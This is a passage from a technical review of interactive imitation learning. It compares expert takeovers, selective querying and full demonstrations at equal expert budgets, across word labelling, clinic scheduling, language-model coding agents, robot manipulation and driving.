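LEAQI made the fewest queries in all three tasks, followed by a version of DAgger that queries only when the policy is uncertain. Ordinary DAgger made far more than either. For the same number of queries, the selective methods were also more accurate. Their advantage was largest for key phrases, moderate for Greek and small for names. On names, LEAQI learned quickly but never quite reached the accuracy of the version without a heuristic. Brantley and colleagues suspect that the difference classifier became too confident about the label "not a name".

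They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without apple tasting, LEAQI learned faster on names and key phrases but stopped improving at a much lower level, as one would expect if wrong labels were entering the data unnoticed. Removing apple tasting made little difference for Greek. When they replaced the heuristic with random labels, LEAQI did no worse than the version that relied on uncertainty alone, because the classifier soon learned to ignore those labels.

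In word labelling, if the expert takes over after one wrong label, the sentence contains at most one extra error, so μ is 1 when performance is the number of correct words. Brantley and colleagues measured annotation effort by counting only labelled words, although they cite earlier research that found annotators also spend a fixed amount of effort on reading. Suppose that reading a sentence takes as much effort as labelling five words. Labelling one chosen word in each of ten sentences then takes 60 units of effort. Labelling every word in three sentences of average length from the news data takes 58.5 units and yields more than 40 labels. A selective learner would therefore do better to pick several words from the same sentence.

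### Booking patients at a clinic

Queries can also go to an optimisation program, which finds good decisions but is too slow to run for every decision. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained a small neural network to replace such a program at a simulated clinic. About 100 patients phone during a booking session, and the network assigns each caller to one of up to four doctors or turns them away. About a quarter of the callers are urgent and most of these phone late, so the network has to keep places free for them. The penalty for turning away a patient is 200 points if the patient is urgent and 50 otherwise. Booking a doctor other than the one the patient prefers is penalised a tenth as much.

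The researchers compared several experts. The full-information expert knows every future call. The deterministic expert plans for a single assumed future, and the stochastic expert considers 5, 15 or 30 possible futures and looks for the decision that works best across them.

In isolated learning, the network trained once on 4,000 sessions of demonstrations, or about 400,000 decisions. In interactive learning, it ran ten sessions at a time, the expert labelled every decision, and the network retrained. After 400 rounds, this also came to 4,000 sessions. The table shows the average cost in 1,000 new sessions and the hours needed for training, including the expert's computing:

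| Expert | Cost, isolated | Cost, interactive | Hours, isolated | Hours, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 2,137.4 | 1,957.0 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Deterministic | 1,961.9 | 1,943.3 | 1 | 18.3 |
| Stochastic, 5 futures | 1,758.3 | 1,748.2 | 3.8 | 17.0 |
| Stochastic, 15 futures | 1,695.1 | 1,693.5 | 12.1 | 25.8 |
| Stochastic, 30 futures | 1,678.5 | 1,674.2 | 23.7 | 45.2 |

Interaction lowered the cost by more than 8 per cent with the full-information expert and by less than 1 per cent with the others. The full-information expert has access to future calls, so it might accept one routine patient because few urgent calls will follow and refuse another because many will. The policy may receive the same bookings as input in both cases, so it cannot learn the difference. The expert's own sessions also cover a narrow range of situations. When the policy ran the sessions, it reached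 states outside that range, where the expert had to plan again. The share of urgent patients turned away then fell from 15.0 to 11.5 per cent. The replanning also made training take 27 times as long.

Choosing a better expert helped much more than interaction did. Demonstrations from the stochastic expert with five futures took 3.8 hours and reduced the cost to 1,758, well below the cost after 13.5 hours of interaction with the full-information expert. The very small gains in the lower rows may partly come from selection, because interactive learning produced 400 policies, from which the best could be chosen on a separate set of sessions, while isolated learning produced only one.

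The expert labelled every decision in these runs, and Gawas and colleagues leave selective querying to future work, but their results suggest two simple ways to save effort. One is to stop after about 2,500 sessions, when improvement started to level off, which would have avoided more than a third of the queries at little loss. The other is to accept less precise answers from the expert. With 30 futures, accepting solutions within 2 per cent of the best one instead of 1 per cent cut training from 99 hours to 45 and raised the cost by only 0.2 per cent.

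### A larger model takes over

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over many turns. In each turn it writes reasoning and a command, such as a web search or a change to a file, and then receives the result. The state is the whole text so far, so an early mistake stays in the policy's input for the rest of the run. Developers often train smaller agents by BC on runs recorded from a larger model, a step called supervised fine-tuning in this field.

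Recent studies add expert help on the smaller model's own runs. The expert is again a model, usually a larger one, so its help uses computing time, and the results are only indirect evidence about human effort. A model can read 30 turns of someone else's work in seconds and continue from there, while a programmer might need half an hour to find out what has gone wrong.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, trained agents to repair software bugs. A smaller model starts the task, and at a random point in the first 30 turns a larger model takes over and finishes it. Training uses only the larger model's turns, and only from runs in which the repair passes all the software's tests. They did not use ordinary DAgger partly because the tests can check a finished repair but not a single suggested command. They also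 discarded runs with obvious loops, such as the same command three times in a row, because training on them could make the agent much worse even when the repair was correct.

One comparison of takeovers with full demonstrations used SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real bugs. Agents trained with takeovers fixed about 14 per cent more bugs than agents trained on full demonstrations with a 7-billion-parameter learner, and 13 per cent more with a 32-billion-parameter one. The best 32-billion agent fixed 40.0 per cent of the bugs. In the same evaluation, an earlier agent trained on about 5,000 full demonstrations fixed 36.4 per cent, although its developers had reported 40.2 per cent. Differences in how researchers run the test can therefore be about as large as the gain from takeovers.

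Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. A 30-billion-parameter expert suggests an action in every turn, and DAgger's coin flip, with a falling mixing weight, picks who acts. They also tested a version in which the expert takes over partway through and finishes the run. Another competitor was on-policy distillation, in which the learner acts alone and then adjusts the probability of each word it wrote towards the expert's. The table gives the share of bugs fixed, out of 466 from the same set:

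| Training | Learner with 4 billion parameters | Learner with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| BC on successful expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Expert finishes the run | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With the smaller learner, DAgger fixed about 20 more bugs than BC. Distillation started slowly because the untrained learner soon got lost when it acted alone. After 3,000 training samples, distillation fixed 13 of 100 bugs and DAgger fixed 20. In DAgger, the expert took some of the turns, which kept the early runs useful. Ross and colleagues likewise saw a small advantage from a gradual handover in Super Mario Bros.

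Li and colleagues also found direct evidence of covariate shift by measuring how far the learner's word probabilities were from the expert's in states the learner had reached. With BC, this distance fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training on the expert's runs continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. However, they matched the methods by training data and updates, not by the cost of the expert's answers, so their results do not show which method makes the best use of an expert budget.

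### A few turns at a time

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) makes that comparison. It counts all of the expert model's input and output, including in runs the researchers later discard. The learner first trains on full demonstrations. It then attempts new tasks, and the expert continues from a random point in each run, either to the end or for only a few turns.

Short continuations gave the best balance of performance and expert cost. Agents trained on them outperformed the best BC agent at 20 per cent lower expert cost on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and at 83 per cent lower cost on a set of command-line tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, five turns of help were nearly as good as continuing to the end and required 22 per cent less text from the expert. Later turns in any long takeover are less useful because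 the expert's own actions lead to those states.

A single turn is not ideal either. It may be too short to show a recovery, and the expert has to read the whole history before writing anything. Suppose the history is 20,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and rereading text the expert has just read costs a tenth as much as reading it the first time, which is a typical price. Ignoring the new text, asking one question about each of five runs costs as much as reading 100,000 tokens, while five consecutive turns in one run cost as much as reading 28,000. As in LazyDAgger's burden formula, a longer takeover spreads the burden of switching over more actions. On HotpotQA, the benefit levelled off after two or three turns.

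### Choosing which failures to ask about

It is often clear after a run whether the agent succeeded, so failure can trigger a query without any estimate of uncertainty. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tested a variant that called the expert only for failed runs and kept only the continuations that succeeded. On HotpotQA, this variant was about as accurate as one that called the expert for all runs and kept the successes, and its expert cost was 30 per cent lower.

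*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SCoRe, a method in which a 72-billion-parameter expert reads a learner's failed run, finds the earliest mistake and replaces only that step. The learner resumes from there, and the expert steps in again only if the learner makes another mistake, up to five times. If the learner then solves the task, this is evidence that the correction was right. The method requires exact replay, because the learner has to return to the moment just before its mistake.

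Most tasks took only one correction. A learner with 7 billion parameters averaged 46.1 points on eight sets of maths and search questions, compared with 43.0 for BC with the same number of training tasks. A further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the learner improves by trial and error, raised this to 52.3, slightly above the expert's 51.1. A correction in a maths task used 811 tokens on average, counting what the expert read and wrote. Finding the first mistake could be most of the work for a human expert, since it means reading the run from the beginning.

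Asking is also pointless if the expert can't do the task. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, studied a small web-browsing agent that could call on GPT-4o after each failure, although GPT-4o solved only 84 of the 125 tasks in one test. Their gate looks up the most similar earlier failures and calculates GPT-4o's success rate on those tasks, giving more weight to the closest matches. The agent asks only if that rate is high enough or there are too few similar cases.

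In that test, the untrained agent solved 30 tasks. The agent was then trained with two versions of a method that contrasts GPT-4o's successful run with the agent's failed one. With the first version, the gate cut the average number of calls from 87 to 70.5, and the agent solved 38 tasks instead of 37.5. With the second, the gate cut calls from 76.5 to 55.5, but the agent solved 42 tasks instead of 44.5. The gate has the same problem that apple tasting is meant to fix in LEAQI. Once it has enough evidence against a type of task, it stops calling GPT-4o on similar ones, so it cannot detect that GPT-4o would have solved the next one.

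### Learners that cannot copy the expert

Nearly all of these agents are much smaller than their experts, which may explain part of the benefit. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, removed the difference in size. They improved a model by reinforcement learning and used the result as the expert for a fresh copy of the original model, which guaranteed that the learner could represent the expert. On number puzzles and two sets of maths problems, BC matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate in the end nor faster to learn. The theory of BC with the logarithmic loss predicts this result.

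BC fell well short when the answers came from a source the learner could not represent, such as a far larger model. That comparison did not include on-policy distillation with the same source, so it does not show whether interaction solves the problem.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues also proved that the problem can arise with a single decision, where errors cannot accumulate. Suppose a maths problem has a short solution that only the expert can produce and a longer one that the learner can also produce. If the expert gives the longer solution in only one of 100 answers, the learner may need about 100 times as many recorded answers. With interaction, the learner can propose the longer solution itself and see how the expert rates it. This works if the expert's ratings favour correct answers, or if its other preferences do not affect the choice among answers the learner can give.

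The choice of expert matters even when the learner can query it. The same small model improved from 25.0 to 32.8 per cent on competition maths problems with one 7-billion-parameter expert, but only to 27.1 per cent with another of the same size. The expert's feedback in this analysis is the probability that it would have written the learner's complete answer, which a language model can calculate but a person cannot.

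## Corrections against full demonstrations at equal expert effort

In studies of language-model agents, researchers can log every word of the expert model's input and output. Robot studies have no comparable record of a person's effort, and many, including the Diff-DAgger experiments, count recordings instead. A stricter test gives every method the same number of expert actions and compares how much the policy improves.

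### A protocol for equal budgets

A fair test keeps everything the same except the rule for collecting data:

1. Every method starts from the same trained policy.
2. Each method collects new expert actions by its own rule until it has B of them. BC spends the budget on full demonstrations, and an interactive method spends it on the parts of runs that follow a takeover.
3. Training uses the same settings for every method and the same mix of old and new data.
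4. Each new policy then attempts the task without help, under the same conditions.

With B at 10,000, the budget pays for 50 demonstrations of 200 steps or 250 takeovers of 40 steps.

The third condition matters because training choices can have a larger effect than data. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, in two ways on the same recordings. The robot succeeded in 4 of 110 trials when training adjusted 0.07 per cent of the network's weights, and in 130 of 200 when it adjusted 16.7 per cent.

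### An alarm inside the policy

Zhao and colleagues followed this protocol to test TimelyDAgger, a robot-gated method for VLAs. A vision-language model in the VLA processes the camera images and the instruction, and an action module turns the result into movements. TimelyDAgger monitors the features, the list of numbers that the vision-language model passes to the action module. An alarm based on the camera images may sound long before the robot needs help, while one based on the actions may sound only after a wrong movement.

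The method works like this:

1. The computer collects the features for every state in the demonstrations. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions in which they vary most.
2. During a run, the computer calculates s = ‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖. Here z is the current list of features, μ is the average over the demonstrations, I is the identity matrix, and P projects onto the directions from step 1. The score s measures the part of the features that the usual variation cannot account for.
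3. The threshold γ comes from separate successful runs. The computer notes the highest score in each and sets γ so that only a chosen fraction of these runs exceed it.
4. When s rises above γ, the expert takes over and finishes the run. If the run succeeds, the expert's part joins the training data.

The threshold also adapts. After each takeover, the computer checks the expert's first few actions. If the expert began by reversing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, and a variable y is set to 1. If there was no such reversal and the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the request probably came too early, and y is −1. Otherwise y is 0. The threshold then changes to

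γ ← γ e^(−βy)

where β sets the step size. With β at 0.1, one reversal lowers the threshold by about 10 per cent, so the robot asks earlier in later runs. In both tasks where Zhao and colleagues switched this adjustment off, the final policy did worse.

### Fifteen comparisons

Zhao and colleagues built 11 tasks in the robot simulator ManiSkill, such as stacking cubes and opening a drawer to move an object. Each policy first learned a task under narrow conditions. The researchers then changed an object's position, orientation or type, collected help for the new conditions and retrained the policy. They tested π0.5 on all 11 tasks and two other VLAs, OpenVLA and X-VLA, on two tasks each, for a total of 15 settings.

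The experiments compared TimelyDAgger with BC on full demonstrations, Diff-DAgger, and a simulated human gate. Diff-DAgger uses the policy's own training loss to decide when to call the expert. In the simulated gate, a program took control when the robot met a fixed criterion for failure. All four methods had the same budget of expert actions within each setting.

| Method | Average success | Settings in which it beat BC | Settings in which it did best |
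|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 49.3% | – | 0 |
| Simulated human gate | 46.9% | 3 | 1 |
| Diff-DAgger | 51.5% | 7 | 1 |
| TimelyDAgger | 70.1% | 15 | 13 |

TimelyDAgger's median gain over BC was 20 percentage points, with a range of 3 to 81. The largest gain was on a task where BC never succeeded and every interactive method succeeded at least 63 per cent of the time. Diff-DAgger's small average lead over BC depends on that task. Without it, Diff-DAgger averages 49.2 per cent and BC 52.8.

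The simulated human gate did worse than behavior cloning in 12 of 15 settings, although all its data came from states the policy had reached. An expert action is therefore not more useful for training just because it comes from a correction.

Good failure detection does not guarantee a better policy. Zhao and colleagues rated each alarm by how well its scores separated failed runs from successful ones, with 100 being perfect. In one stacking task, Diff-DAgger's alarm scored 90, but the policy trained on its data succeeded in only 54 per cent of tests, compared with 75 per cent for BC. In a task with a toy aubergine, the alarm scored only 71, but Diff-DAgger's policy succeeded in 55 per cent of tests, compared with 47 per cent for BC. CRSAIL's distance measure detected failures slightly better than TimelyDAgger's alarm in two settings, but the researchers did not train policies on data collected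 with it.

### The moment of takeover

To isolate the effect of timing, Zhao and colleagues removed the alarm and had the expert take over at a fixed step. The robot had to open a drawer and then grasp an object lying at an unfamiliar angle. They tested six takeover steps, with the same number of expert actions and the same training for each. The retrained policy succeeded in 42 per cent of tests when the expert took over immediately and in 78 per cent when the expert waited until step 80.

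An immediate takeover is a full demonstration, and BC also scored 42 per cent on what appears to be the same task in the main comparison. TimelyDAgger scored 66 per cent there, so its gate achieved about two thirds of the improvement from the best fixed step, which nobody would know in advance on a new task.

A made-up task shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a run takes 100 steps and the policy already does everything well except a grasp between steps 60 and 80. The budget is 1,200 expert actions.

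- Full demonstrations: the budget pays for 12 runs, each with 20 steps of grasping. That is 240 useful actions, or 20 per cent of the budget.
- Takeover at step 60: the expert acts for 40 steps in each run, so the budget pays for 30 runs and 600 useful actions, or 50 per cent.
- Takeover after a failed grasp: the expert might need 25 steps to put the object back, 20 to grasp it and 20 to finish. If the awkward starting position makes half of the new grasp unlike a normal one, only 10 of the 65 actions are useful, or 15 per cent.

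An expert can waste actions on what the policy can already do by taking over too early, or on undoing the error by taking over too late. Zhao and colleagues measure this with the Target-Aligned Supervision Ratio (TASR). For each task, they mark the stretch of a successful run in which the changed condition matters. TASR is the share of the expert's retained actions that match this stretch and stay close to the reference run. For full demonstrations of one drawer task, TASR was only 17 per cent, as most of the expert's actions went to other parts of the task.

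Within a setting, methods with a higher TASR usually produced better policies. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 and was positive in 14 of 15 settings, but each correlation was computed from only four methods. One clear exception was a task with unfamiliar household objects, where the simulated human gate had a TASR of 72 per cent and BC 49 per cent, yet their policies succeeded almost equally often (49 and 48 per cent). TASR also requires someone to mark the stretch by hand, which is feasible when the experimenter has chosen what to change. The design also favours well-timed takeovers, because each task had one difficult stage. If a policy were weak throughout a task, full demonstrations would waste less expert effort.

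In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied delayed takeovers in simulated driving and on a simulated walking body. They also found that policies trained on delayed takeovers did worse overall than policies trained on prompt ones. If a supervisor brakes just before the car hits a tree, the recording shows how to avoid a tree at close range but not how to stay on the road. To remedy this, they had the supervisor roughly indicate the delay, then trained a second network to estimate which earlier actions had led to the takeover. The policy learned to copy the corrections and avoid those actions, and it crashed less often.

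A similar pattern appears in text generation. *PIVOT* (2026) fixed the amount of text a teacher model could contribute to each logic puzzle solution and varied when it stepped in. On Minesweeper puzzles, the student's success rate was 14.8 per cent when the teacher began the solution, 19.3 per cent when the teacher stepped in after a short attempt by the student, and 12.5 per cent when the teacher waited longest.

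Recordings of undoing can be useful, however. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked operators to undo on purpose. When failure seemed close, the operator moved the robot back to a position familiar from the demonstrations, completed the current step from there and ended the run. They compared this with ordinary takeovers and full demonstrations, using equal amounts of human-collected data, on a task in which two robot arms put a shirt on a hanger. RaC did best, followed by ordinary takeovers and then full demonstrations. It succeeded 78 per cent of the time with five hours of data and needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations for the same performance.

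Hu and colleagues explain that backing away from a half-hung shirt takes less precision than hanging it, so the policy needs fewer examples to learn to retreat, after which it can try again. If each attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the robot can always retreat, three attempts in a row fail only 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4³). Learning to retreat therefore helps when a policy often misses by chance. It helps less when the policy has never learned the operation, as in many of the tasks that Zhao and colleagues designed. Part of RaC's advantage over demonstrations may also come from the policy's unassisted successes, which were added to the training data without counting towards the human budget.

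### A program in place of a supervisor

Zhao and colleagues used a program as the expert in all 15 settings and assumed it could finish the task from any state in which it took over, which people cannot always do. The poor result for human gating also depends on the study's rule for when a person would step in, and the evidence about that rule is mixed.

Some studies suggest the rule is realistic. The eight supervisors in *Q-OIL* tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), many participants waited until the end of the task to correct the robot. Zhu and colleagues found that their supervisors sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the policy would recover.

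Results from *I3L*, however, suggest that people can do much better than the rule. Starting from the same policies, the researchers added either 100 full demonstrations or 100 runs with human-timed corrections. Average success on eight tasks rose from 25.6 to 58.3 per cent with demonstrations and to 93.9 per cent with corrections, which did better on every task. The comparison matched the number of runs rather than expert actions, but training used only the corrected parts of the runs, so matching actions would probably show a larger advantage for corrections.

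Two of those eight tasks come close to testing the rule directly. Both ran in a simulator, where a program performed the corrections but a person decided when each one began and ended. On a task with a fridge and a radio, the policy succeeded in 39.6 per cent of runs before the extra training, 30.4 per cent after 100 more demonstrations, and 90.0 per cent after 100 corrected runs collected in four rounds. Collecting all the corrections in a single batch still raised success to 80.0 per cent, so repeated retraining accounts for only a small part of the gain. The contrast with Zhao and colleagues' results shows that the failure-triggered rule is a poor basis for judging human supervisors in general, but it doesn't prove that better timing was the cause, because the tasks and policies also differ.

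The physical trials of Zhao and colleagues support the same conclusion. A robot had to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a board that had moved. With equal budgets, TimelyDAgger succeeded most often at both new board positions, followed by human gating and then BC. The reported rates come from sequences of 30 consecutive trials per method that the researchers selected, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

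### Handing control back

In TimelyDAgger, the expert always finishes the run, even if the policy could complete the last part. AutoIntervene also decides when to return control to the policy. Tang and Zhi (2026) tested AutoIntervene on nine tasks with two physical robot arms, including folding towels and packing boxes.

Their policies plan 100 actions at a time. Five times a second, the computer searches the training runs for moments that looked similar from every camera and compares the planned movement with the recorded ones. If the scene looks too unfamiliar or the movement differs too much in two consecutive checks, the operator takes over. The policy keeps planning while the operator works and regains control when two consecutive plans match the recordings again.

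While the policy is in control, the computer compares the policy's plans only with stretches of the training runs that move forward as the task progresses. Otherwise, a towel that looked the same before and after a fold could match the wrong stage. After a takeover, the operator may have completed part of the task, so the computer searches all the training runs.

Each direction also has its own thresholds, set using six demonstrations held out of training. The policy must meet a stricter standard to regain control than to keep it, so small changes in the score don't switch control back and forth. On one box-packing task, AutoIntervene interrupted none of ten normal runs, while adapted versions of two older gates interrupted eight and nine.

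For seven of the tasks, Tang and Zhi compared automatic takeovers with takeovers timed by the operator and with ten extra full demonstrations. Each initial policy had learned from 30 demonstrations. The averages after two rounds of corrections were:

| Data added for each task | Success without help | Extra time at the controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 0 s |
| Ten full demonstrations | 56.0% | 465.5 s |
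| Takeovers timed by the operator | 68.6% | 179.9 s |
| AutoIntervene | 80.0% | 122.9 s |

AutoIntervene beat the extra demonstrations on all seven tasks, with the operator at the controls for about a quarter as long. Takeovers timed by the operator beat the extra demonstrations on only four tasks. Tang and Zhi suggest that operators often kept control too long after a recovery, which filled their recordings with behaviour the policy had already learned. On the two longest tasks, three rounds of AutoIntervene raised success from 28 to 88 per cent and from 8 to 48 per cent, while extra demonstrations reached 52 and 28 per cent respectively.

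The corrections took less expert time than the demonstrations and still did better, so the two budgets were not equal. The size of the saving is less certain, because the ten extra demonstrations averaged 47 seconds each, compared with 33 seconds for the original 30. At the original pace, AutoIntervene would have saved about 62 per cent of the demonstration time instead of 74 per cent. Training also drew a third of its examples from each round's new corrections, which made up a much smaller share of the recordings, and that extra weight may have contributed to the result. Each success rate comes from 25 trials, so a single success changes it by four points.

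### What more demonstrations buy

The value of a correction also depends on how much the policy would gain from another demonstration. Cowling measured this with a low-cost robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The training sets contained 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations, and each larger set included all the smaller ones. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a policy without earlier robot training, competed with the better version of π0.5:

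| Demonstrations | ACT, successes in 40 trials | π0.5, successes in 40 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 |
| 25 | 11 | 28 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 |

For ACT, going from 50 to 100 demonstrations raised success from 45 to 93 per cent. At 17 seconds each, the 50 extra demonstrations take about 14 minutes of operator time, and few correction methods could improve on that by much. The next 100 demonstrations produced no measurable gain, so even a modest benefit from corrections would beat them. Whether corrections or demonstrations work better can therefore depend on how much data the policy already has, even for the same robot and task.

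Cowling warns against treating the flat parts of these curves as natural limits. Every policy trained for the same number of steps, so a policy with 200 demonstrations trained on each example about one-seventeenth as often as a policy with 12. The π0.5 policy with the largest set trained on each example only about twice, and longer training might have helped. The study also covers only one task, one arm and one operator.

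Video of the failed trials shows that, with 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it reached the ball more often but frequently lost it, and with 100 or more it rarely failed to reach or hold it. From 25 demonstrations on, π0.5 reached the ball in 37 or 38 of 40 trials but carried it in only 28 to 31. Every further demonstration spent time on reaching, which π0.5 could already do. A well-timed takeover should fill this kind of gap between reaching and carrying, although Cowling did not test corrections.

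The content of demonstrations can matter more than their number. In the recordings Cowling used, the operator stayed still for a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. A diffusion policy trained on them failed to start in 106 of 110 trials. When Cowling cut the idle openings, which made up 17 per cent of recorded frames, the same kind of policy failed to start in only 15 of 150. Measuring expert effort in frames would have counted that idle time in full.

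Small tests can hide differences like these. Cowling ran 12 trained policies twice on the same ten ball positions, and each policy's two scores differed by two successes on average. Two policies tested ten times each must differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Costs outside the budget

*Back to Reality for Imitation Learning* (2021) proposed judging robot learning by total time and human supervision time instead of by the amount of data. It warns that the method that needs the fewest recordings may not be the fastest. Comparing methods at an equal number of expert actions leaves at least four kinds of time or effort uncounted.

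Control time leaves out the time an operator spends watching the policy. In AutoIntervene's comparison, the operator who timed the takeovers contributed corrections from ten successful runs, the same number as the extra demonstrations. If each run lasted as long as a demonstration, watching all ten took as much time as demonstrating the task ten times, and any failed runs added to that. The operator may therefore have saved no time overall, despite spending 61 per cent less time in control.

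Resets can take longer than the task. In Cowling's tests, the operator had 20 seconds to put the balls back after each trial, and an average demonstration took 17 seconds. *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) counted all the work of recording a humanoid robot, including setup, troubleshooting and resets. One recording took about 141 person-seconds, partly because a second person had to reset the scene.

*ASkDAgger* (2025) shows how much such overheads can change a comparison. In an assembly task, a teacher could either show the robot the correct action or relabel a wrong one by naming a goal for which it would have been right. Showing the action took 7.0 seconds of the teacher's time, and relabelling took 7.5. But the robot also had to carry out the action it was shown, which brought the total to about 40 seconds with computing and resets, compared with about 8 for relabelling. These timings come from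 a video of one experiment.

Calibrating the gate takes data as well. AutoIntervene's six calibration demonstrations were a sixth of what the operator initially recorded for each task, and they could have been used for training instead. TimelyDAgger needs separate successful runs to set its first threshold.

Retraining after every round of corrections uses computing time and can leave the operator waiting. In Cowling's study, one training run for π0.5 took 10.5 hours (6,000 steps of about 6.3 seconds each). At that rate, four rounds would take 42 hours, while a single batch of demonstrations would need one run.

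The interface also affects how much expert time a correction takes. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) found that, on both of its physical tasks, operators were faster with a leader arm that moves together with the robot than with a keyboard or virtual-reality controllers. It also found that short corrections took much less time to collect than full runs.

Suppose a policy can reach the desired success rate with either 50 more demonstrations or 100 takeovers of five seconds each. With Cowling's times, a run takes 17 seconds and a reset takes 20 seconds. If the policy succeeds without help in a third of its runs, collecting 100 takeovers requires 150 runs.

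| What counts as effort | 50 demonstrations | 100 takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the controls | 850 s | 500 s |
| Time at the controls and watching | 850 s | 2,550 s |
| Controls, watching and resets | 1,850 s | 5,550 s |
| Controls and resets, if the robot calls for help | 1,850 s | 3,500 s |

The takeovers require 41 per cent fewer expert actions than the demonstrations but three times as much of the person's time. If the robot calls for help, the person no longer has to watch it, but the takeovers still take almost twice as long as the demonstrations because someone has to reset the scene 150 times instead of 50. They take less time than the demonstrations only if the robot can also reset the scene by itself and each call for help adds less than 3.5 seconds to the person's time.

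## Experiments in which a person decides when to step in

Measuring a budget by the number of expert actions means counting every action as equally good. That is reasonable when a program supplies the actions, but the quality of a person's actions depends on how the researchers collect them.

### Labels from people who are not in control

Labelling is awkward for drivers because the car does not respond to them. DAgger's coin flip is also a problem because the car follows the person's commands in some steps and not in others. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that this feels like a delay in the steering, and that people tend to over-correct when they sense they have lost some control.

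*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested how well people can label a robot's runs. Ten students who knew robotics taught a robot arm to push one object at least 10 cm away from three others. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 of the robot's runs. Half the students did the labelling first. To label a run, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved.

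For each student, the researchers trained one network on the 60 demonstrations and another on the first 20 demonstrations plus the 40 labelled runs. They tested each network 30 times. The networks trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40 per cent.

Five of the students later gave five more demonstrations each and tried to reproduce their own commands with the mouse. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. Squaring these correlations shows that the mouse labels accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in the same person's controller commands for rotation and 5 per cent for extension.

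DAgger's proofs assume that the expert's answer depends only on the state. In this experiment it also depended on the interface, so the same student was in effect a different expert with a controller than with a mouse, and no single policy can copy both experts.

Poor labels may explain only part of the gap. The half-trained robot reached places where the arm had to back up or turn sharply, so the second network also had more complicated behaviour to learn. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

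Laskey and colleagues also simulated 100 small grid worlds with a program as the expert. Labels on the learner's own states helped a simple linear policy but not a more flexible one, as the later theory of Foster and colleagues would predict. With the flexible policy, both methods still reached the expert's level when 30 per cent of the labels were random, because random mistakes, unlike consistent ones, average out. A team with a large network and a human expert may therefore gain little from DAgger's choice of states and perform somewhat worse because of its labels.

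### HG-DAgger

Kelly and colleagues gave the person full control for as long as they wanted it. Their method, HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), works like this:

1. BC on demonstrations gives a first policy, which consists of an ensemble of networks.
2. The policy drives while the person watches. If the car gets into a situation the person considers unsafe, they take the wheel, bring the car back to safety and return control.
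3. Only the steps under the person's control join the training data.
4. The policy retrains on all the data, and the loop returns to step 2.

The computer also records the policy's doubt at the moment of each takeover. Doubt is d = ‖diag(C)‖, where C is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs, so it is high when the networks' outputs differ. The safety threshold is the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers, which involve policies similar to the final one. EnsembleDAgger lacked this kind of method for setting a threshold.

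The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. The policy received distances, heading and speed instead of camera images. BC, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, which was trained on 10,000 labels. They then received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds.

In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. By then the mixing weight β had fallen from 0.85 to 0.44, so the car ignored the person in more than half of the steps. Kelly and colleagues suspect that this made the labels worse, though they did not measure label quality. HG-DAgger also lets the person choose from a much wider range of situations. DAgger collects 2,000 labels in 2,000 steps of driving, but a person who is in control a quarter of the time watches 8,000 steps to supply as many.

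When the final policy started in states with doubt below the threshold, the simulated car had about one collision every 1,650 metres, compared with one every 130 metres from similar states with doubt above it. These experiments used the threshold only to assess the policy, not to decide who drove.

Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a full-sized car. The obstacles were simulated, and a safety driver was on board:

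| Method | Collisions | Times the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The BC and DAgger cars each drove only about a kilometre. A car that averages one collision per kilometre would still drive a kilometre without a collision more than a third of the time, so the test is too short to show that HG-DAgger was safer than DAgger. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for further trials.

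### Learning from the absence of a takeover

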